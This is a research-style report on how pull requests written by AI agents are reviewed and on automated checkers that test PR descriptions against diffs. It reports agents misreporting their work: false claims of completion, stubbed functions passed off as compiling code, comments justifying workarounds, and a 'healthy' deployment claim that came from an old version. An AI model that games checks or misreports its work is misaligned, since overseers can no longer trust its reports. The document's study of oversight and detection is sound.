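Other projects review nearly all PRs. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports that in five repositories, 89% of agentic PRs and 95% of human PRs received a review or comment from an account other than the author's. In one of them, airbyte, people were much stricter with agents' PRs than with each other's. Of 162 human PRs, only 17 had approval from someone other than the author, but 152 were merged, usually by their authors. Of the 97 agentic PRs without such approval, eight were merged.

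Review rates also differ widely between agents. According to *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), review records exist for 51.2% of Copilot's PRs but only 5.4% of Codex's. A manual check of 364 merged agentic PRs in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that 79.1% showed no exchange of feedback and no commits by a reviewer. In that sample, people had visibly intervened in 29 of Copilot's 49 PRs but only one of Codex's 167.

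A recorded approval doesn't prove that anyone read more than the title, or even that a person gave it. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines a financial technology start-up where agents worked through employees' accounts, so an agent's approval could appear under an employee's name.

### What happened to review when output doubled

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

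| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PRs per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a PR | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| PRs with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| PRs with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| PRs with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| PRs that people approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

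PRs per developer rose to 2.09 times their earlier level and the company's total to 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Reviewers examined more PRs than before, but not enough to keep up. If the earlier percentages also apply to the start of 2025, the number of PRs that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, from 11% of the old total to 32% of one three times as large.

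The typical reviewer commented on about three PRs a month throughout, and handled most of the extra work by approving more PRs without comment. The records don't show whether these approvals followed a careful reading of sound code or a glance at the description, but careful reading is less likely because PRs were longer and there were twice as many per reviewer.

This shift had little visible effect on the outcomes the company tracked. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of PRs that reversed earlier ones also fell slightly. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but warn that these measures miss many defects. The merge rate is also a weaker measure of quality once automated tools can approve changes, as they could at this company near the end of the study. Neither measure would reveal a false description of working code, since such code wouldn't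 need to be reversed.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) cites an industry claim that 80% of PRs receive no human comments when AI review is on. In contrast, it finds that projects merged 45.20% of PRs reviewed only by AI and 68.37% of those reviewed only by people, but merge rates don't measure how often people comment. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 79% of PRs had no human comment in April 2026, close to the claimed 80%. The share was already about 61% before the target, so AI review can account for only part of the 79%.

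### Anthropic and the Bun port

The pressure on reviewers is probably greater at the companies that make coding agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code in May 2026. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. In a test on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

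Anthropic says its engineers direct and review Claude's work, and calls human code review a new bottleneck, but doesn't say what share of changes a person reads. One employee wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is one person's remark about bad days, but it illustrates the loss of understanding that could come from directing changes without reading them closely.

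Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes one project in much more detail. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs. Anthropic acquired it in December 2025 and employs Sumner. In May 2026 he supervised up to 64 copies of Claude as they translated Bun's 535,496 lines from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust, in 11 days. The final change added just over a million lines. To read all of it as it was written, he would have had to read more than one line a second without sleeping.

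He relied on several other checks:

- **AI reviewers:** two separate copies of Claude reviewed each change and looked for reasons why it was wrong.
- **Tests:** Bun's existing tests, which made over a million individual checks, had to pass on every supported system. Sumner confirmed by hand that they were really running.
- **His own reading:** he read the translation guide, watched the agents' output, checked that the reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and compared much of the old and new code side by side.

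The AI reviewers received the diff but none of the reasoning of the agent that wrote it. This was a sensible precaution, because an inaccurate description could have misled them.

Sumner could have followed the project far more quickly through its commit messages. At five seconds each, he could have read the titles of all the commits, about 6,500 of them, in nine hours. He doesn't claim to have done this, but the time saved is a reason someone supervising many agents might read descriptions instead of code.

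The port introduced 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and then broke), all since fixed. That seems few for a change this large, though there may be others not yet found. The port was also unusually easy to check, because the team had existing tests and an old program to compare it with, which a team adding a new feature would not have.

### Claims that the work is finished

An agent's closing summary is often the first description a developer reads. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of respondents said they often encountered agents that claimed to have finished while parts were missing or broken. Yang and colleagues similarly found that most of the false claims that users challenged overstated success.

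The 41% is a share of developers, not of tasks. If 5% of an agent's reports were false, a developer who gave it 20 tasks a day would see an average of one false claim a day, and might well call that "often". People can report only the false claims they notice, and those who read least will notice the fewest. The figure also doesn't show which models are worst, because 91% of respondents used more than one tool, or whether models are improving, because this was a single survey.

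When Sumner asked Claude to get all parts of the Bun project to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with stubs, which are placeholders that don't do the real work. A report that everything compiled would have been true, but it would have misled anyone who took it to mean that the functions worked. Sumner also noticed suspiciously long comments that justified workarounds. He told the AI reviewers to reject these, and both problems stopped within hours.

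Another stand-in was still in the code after the merge. Bun keeps a list of long file names, and an agent had set the size of each block of the list to 64 instead of 2,048. A comment beside the number marked it as a stand-in until a later phase of the work. The smaller size cut the maximum number of names from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects reached the new limit. The agent had described the unfinished work accurately, but in one comment among a million lines. Sumner chose these examples himself, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

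Anthropic reports that its own staff's sessions with Claude had a 76% success rate on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude counts a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. This rate doesn't measure how often the agent misreports a failure. An agent that fails in 24 of 100 sessions could admit every failure. If it admits only half, it will describe 88 sessions as successful, and 12 of those descriptions (about 14%) will be false.

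## Automatic checks of a description against the code

If people read descriptions instead of code, a program could check whether each description agrees with its diff. A good checker should pass "Raise the report timeout from 30 to 60 seconds and remove the log line" for a diff that does both, and flag versions that reverse the numbers or mention nonexistent tests. Whether it should flag a version that leaves out the log line's removal depends on how complete readers expect a description to be.

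### Four kinds of checker

The simplest checkers apply fixed rules to files and names. The score by Gong and colleagues, for example, checks for a test file in the diff if the description mentions tests. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* applied a stricter rule to ten fixes that agents claimed to have made, searching for the code each agent had named and for the place where the agent said that code was used. Four claims failed, most often because the agent had given the wrong location. The published percentages imply that another two were too vague to check, so this kind of rule may not catch a false claim if it is vague.

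Other checkers use embedding similarity, which raised many false alarms on agents' pull requests. A checker can also use the probability that the generating model assigned to each word, which may be lower when the model invents something. Someone reading a finished pull request rarely has these probabilities, but another model can estimate how likely the text is.

Finally, a checker can give the description and the diff to a language model and ask whether they match. This is the most flexible approach because the model can, in principle, recognise that a timeout went up instead of down without a rule for that case.

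### Similarity and confidence as warning signs

Liu and colleagues tested 26 automatic measures on the commit messages they had labelled by hand. They scored each measure by its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen hallucinated message a higher warning score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect measure gives 100%.

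Among measures that don't need a human-written message, the best single one Liu and colleagues report was the embedding similarity between the message and the diff, at only 61.7%. It seems to have worked in reverse, with hallucinated messages tending to be closer to the diff than sound ones. A message that copies names from the diff but misdescribes what happened to them would produce this pattern. Llama 3.1's confidence scored 60.0%, also in the unexpected direction, which they attribute to overconfidence. A low BLEU score was a slightly better sign of hallucination (about 65%), but computing it requires a human-written message, which would usually make the generated one unnecessary.

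Combining the measures raised the AUC to 75.3%. One of the more useful measures was attribution, an estimate of how much each part of the input influenced the output. Messages that drew little on the changed lines were more likely to be hallucinations.

The combined result is probably too optimistic, because Liu and colleagues seem to have fitted and scored the combination on the same 717 messages. Its accuracy was 78% to 79%, but a program that never flagged a message would have been right about 79% of the time, because about a fifth of the messages were hallucinations.

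### A benchmark with planted errors

Zhang and colleagues tested language models as judges on their benchmark, CodeFuse-CommitEval, which they built in three steps:

1. They took 50,000 human-written commit messages from Apache projects.
2. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote messages to plant one of seven kinds of error.
3. Claude also wrote its own message from each diff. The researchers kept an original only if it meant the same as Claude's message. They kept a corrupted version only if Claude's message agreed with the original and not with the corruption.

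This left 32,160 consistent messages and 19,967 inconsistent ones. In a manual check of 700 of the inconsistent messages, 694 conflicted with the diff. Six open models then judged every message five times, and the majority verdict counted.

The paper reports that, on average, the models flagged 85.95% of inconsistent messages (recall), and 80.28% of the messages they flagged were actually inconsistent (precision). They did not flag 63.8% of consistent messages (specificity). The paper concludes that the models recognise inconsistent messages more reliably than consistent ones.

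The paper appears to have swapped its recall and specificity figures. It also reports the share of each kind of error that each model caught. For DeepSeek-V3.1, these shares combine to 73.05% of all inconsistent messages, exactly the figure printed as its specificity. Its printed accuracy also fits only if the two labels are swapped. Of the 1,507 messages that all six models got wrong, 1,272 were inconsistent, which also suggests that inconsistent messages were harder to classify.

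On this reading, the average model caught 63.8% of the inconsistent messages and wrongly flagged about 14% of the consistent ones. The 80.28% is then the share of messages judged consistent that really were, and about 74% of the flagged messages were inconsistent.

The next table uses the corrected reading. It shows the six models' average published detection rates alongside those of Kimi-K2, which caught the most errors with the plain prompt.

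| Planted error | Messages | Caught, average | Caught by Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong file | 189 | 73% | 91% |
| Wrong component | 5,242 | 69% | 92% |
| Phantom change | 4,140 | 66% | 94% |
| Wrong operation, such as "add" for "remove" | 6,856 | 66% | 82% |
| Omission | 176 | 64% | 85% |
| Wrong function | 381 | 61% | 82% |
| False purpose | 2,983 | 47% | 67% |

False statements about a change's purpose were the hardest errors to detect, since a model can't look up a purpose in the diff as it can a file name. The averages understate what a well-chosen model would detect, because they include Llama-3.1-8B, which caught only 22% of all errors.

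### Examples, reasoning steps and more code

Zhang and colleagues then tried three changes to the plain prompt. They added one consistent and one inconsistent example, told the model to follow a reviewer's reasoning steps, or supplied 20 more lines of code around each changed block.

| Prompt | Inconsistent messages caught | Consistent messages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63.8% | 14.1% |
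| With two examples | 61.2% | 10.7% |
| With reasoning steps | 70.4% | 18.9% |
| With more surrounding code | 60.6% | 12.8% |

These effects differ from the paper's account because of the swapped labels. With the examples, the models were more willing to accept a message, so they raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors. One message referred to a `renderObject`, but the diff changed a `domObject`. Kimi-K2 flagged the mismatch when given the plain prompt but dismissed it as loose terminology when given the examples.

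The apparent benefit of reasoning steps comes entirely from Llama-3.1-8B, which went from catching 22% of the errors to 70%, while its false alarms rose from 12% to 46%. The other five models together caught slightly fewer errors with reasoning steps than without them. Of those five, Kimi-K2 did catch more errors, going from 85% to 92%, but its false alarms rose from 17% to 22%.

Five of the six models caught fewer errors when they were also given the code surrounding a change. Two of the larger models still became slightly more accurate overall because they also raised fewer false alarms.

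### Why most alarms may be false

A checker that looks good on this benchmark could be frustrating in practice, because 38% of the benchmark's messages are inconsistent. If far fewer real descriptions are wrong, most of the alarms will concern sound ones. Take 10,000 descriptions, of which 1.7% are inconsistent, the share of agents' pull requests that Gong and colleagues flagged. With the average model's rates, the result is:

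```
Inconsistent:   170 × 0.638    ≈   108 true alarms
Consistent:   9,830 × 0.1405   ≈ 1,381 false alarms
Share of alarms that are right:  108 ÷ 1,489 ≈ 7%
```

The table repeats the calculation for an error rate of 20%, which is close to the rates in hand-checked samples of commit messages generated by older models. It also includes the result of taking the paper's labels as printed and the result for gpt-oss-20B, the most accurate model with the plain prompt.

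| Rates used | 1.7% of descriptions inconsistent | 20% inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Average model, corrected labels | 108 true, 1,381 false (7% right) | 1,276 true, 1,124 false (53% right) |
| gpt-oss-20B, corrected labels | 136 true, 1,068 false (11% right) | 1,598 true, 869 false (65% right) |
| Average model, labels as printed | 146 true, about 3,560 false (4% right) | 1,719 true, 2,896 false (37% right) |

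Both the 1.7% and the 20% are assumptions here. Nobody has measured how often current models' descriptions are wrong across ordinary projects, and the share for agents' pull requests could be nearer 5%. A checker's error rates may also change with the kind of text it reads.

An alarm that is right only 7% of the time still carries some information, because a flagged description is about four times as likely to be wrong as a randomly chosen one. Only 0.7% of unflagged descriptions would be wrong. But a reviewer would have to dismiss about 13 false alarms for each real error. If each alarm takes two minutes to check, finding one error would take nearly half an hour, which may be worthwhile for security fixes but not for routine commits. Reviewers might also start to ignore the alarms. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 14% to about 1.1% for half of the alarms to be right.

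Gong and colleagues recommend running such checks before a human reviewer sees the pull request. An alarm could then go back to the agent that wrote the description, so a false alarm would use some computing time instead of a person's attention. However, the agent might respond by making a true description vaguer, since a vague claim is harder to contradict.

### How realistic the planted errors are

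The types of error in the benchmark differ considerably from those in agents' pull requests. Omissions and placeholder text made up about two-fifths of the pull-request mismatches that Gong and colleagues sorted by hand, but the benchmark has no placeholders, and omissions make up less than 1% of its inconsistent messages. Phantom changes make up 21%, less than half their share in the pull requests.

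Planted errors also differ from the mistakes a generator makes unintentionally. A model told to deceive plants an error by making a small change to an otherwise accurate message. A generator may instead confuse two similar functions, or describe a step that the agent planned and then abandoned, and another model reading the same diff could also accept that mistake as correct.

The researchers' filtering probably made both consistent and corrupted messages easier to classify. They kept a consistent message only if Claude, seeing just the diff, wrote an equivalent one. This would tend to remove correct messages with information from an issue or a conversation, which are the most likely to trigger false alarms. Corrupted messages went through a similar filter, so the remaining false purposes are mostly for changes whose real purpose Claude could infer from the code. Only 37% of the false purposes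 that Claude wrote passed this filter.

The changes were small too. Diffs averaged 36 lines and messages 85 characters. On the other hand, all six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better on the same test.

Hand-labelled descriptions from agents' pull requests would make a better test. The sample that Gong and colleagues used to test their score is a start, but it contains only 42 clearly misaligned descriptions. If a checker caught 36 of them (86%), the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 72% to 93%. A larger set should also label individual claims, so that one false sentence among several true ones counts as an error.

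### Checkers tested on real text

FaithDetector, a checker that Yang and colleagues built with GPT-6 Astra, has the best results on text that agents actually wrote. It automates their claim-by-claim check of agents' chat reports, looks for the kinds of error the researchers had found in earlier conversations, and gives the evidence for each verdict.

The researchers tested it on 2,356 hand-labelled claims from other conversations. For comparison, they gave the same model the same records and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

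| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Recall | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 2.2% | 4.2% |

These figures imply that FaithDetector caught about 420 of some 480 unfaithful claims, while the simple request caught about 290. Both used the same model, so the instructions made the difference. The simple request didn't include an instruction to check every claim, so the model may have stopped after finding the most obvious problems. For example, the simple request missed a claim that a list had "infinite scroll", although the saved code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button.

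Some of FaithDetector's false alarms are debatable. In one case, an agent wrote that installing a program's packages created a certain file, as the installation command normally does. FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had confirmed that the file existed afterwards. The annotators accepted the claim, so the flag counted as a false alarm, but a stricter annotator might have agreed with FaithDetector.

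The 2.2% false-alarm rate is per claim, and a description usually contains several claims. If errors were independent, a report with six faithful claims would have about a 13% chance of at least one false alarm. That is close to the average model's false-alarm rate on the commit messages, so FaithDetector could still have the base-rate problem. Its false alarms would be easier to dismiss, though, because each identifies a particular claim and gives the evidence.

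*HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a related checker from the software company Atlassian, which uses language models to compare machine-written review comments with the diff. In one example, a change made a program fetch a user's details in the background, but the comment warned of a database attack unrelated to the changed lines. The best version reached 85% for both precision and recall, and a check cost just under one cent on average. Alarms are more likely to be right in this task because hallucinations are common. Liu and colleagues found them in 43% to 47% of generated review comments.

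Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also compared the checker's verdicts with developers' reactions to comments in Atlassian's live review system, and the two agreed up to 67% of the time. Developers' reactions are a weaker test of accuracy, since a developer can dislike a true comment for being trivial. The researchers propose using the checker as a safeguard, but no published study appears to report what happens when a checker of commit messages or PR descriptions runs in a live review system.

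Other tests show how much a judge's reliability depends on the task. Wan and colleagues found that their judge of commit messages agreed with the final human labels slightly more than the human raters agreed with each other (kappa 0.849 against 0.817), and concluded that it was more reliable than people. That comparison favours the judge, because final labels agreed by several people contain fewer mistakes than one person's labels.

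The language model in Dautovi and Wu's system for judging the evidence in pull requests gave inconsistent verdicts. They ran the system three times on each of 19 pull requests, with settings meant to prevent random variation, and the verdicts differed in 25% of the comparisons between runs. Taking the majority verdict of three runs helped little. In a separate comparison, their fixed rule for unit tests gave the same verdict every time.

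The model's explanations also contained errors. In 21 of the 77 cases where it wrote that a pull request added no test, the diff contained a test file. The system avoids such errors in its verdict on unit tests by letting the rule overrule the model. A description checker could likewise use rules to check whether a file or function changed, and a model to check claims that need interpretation.

### Claims that the diff cannot settle

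Comparing a description with the diff cannot verify some claims, such as that the agent ran the tests. Even with the session record or the test results, a checker must confirm that they belong to the right version. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live program was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from an older version, and the new one had not yet started.

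Claims about what a change achieves can also depend on code outside the diff. Another agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the findings. Checking the diff would confirm the new limit. But the page's code, which the agent had not changed, still requested 100 results at a time, so the user would have seen no difference.

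The reason for a change is the hardest claim to verify. In one of the benchmark's examples, a programmer had removed a debugging line from the Apache Doris database because it could cause a bug. The corrupted message stated that the removal improved monitoring. The model gpt-oss-20B accepted this with all four prompts, and with the reasoning steps it also explained how the line could have distorted the measurements. The researchers found the real reason in the original commit, which the model had not received.

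Zhang and colleagues accepted only "consistent" or "inconsistent" as an answer, so a model that couldn't tell had to guess. A practical checker should have a third answer for claims that its evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Giving it the linked issues and discussions would let it confirm some of the stated reasons for changes. But Sun and colleagues found that such records often don't explain why a change was needed, and the checker could then only mark the stated reason as unverified.
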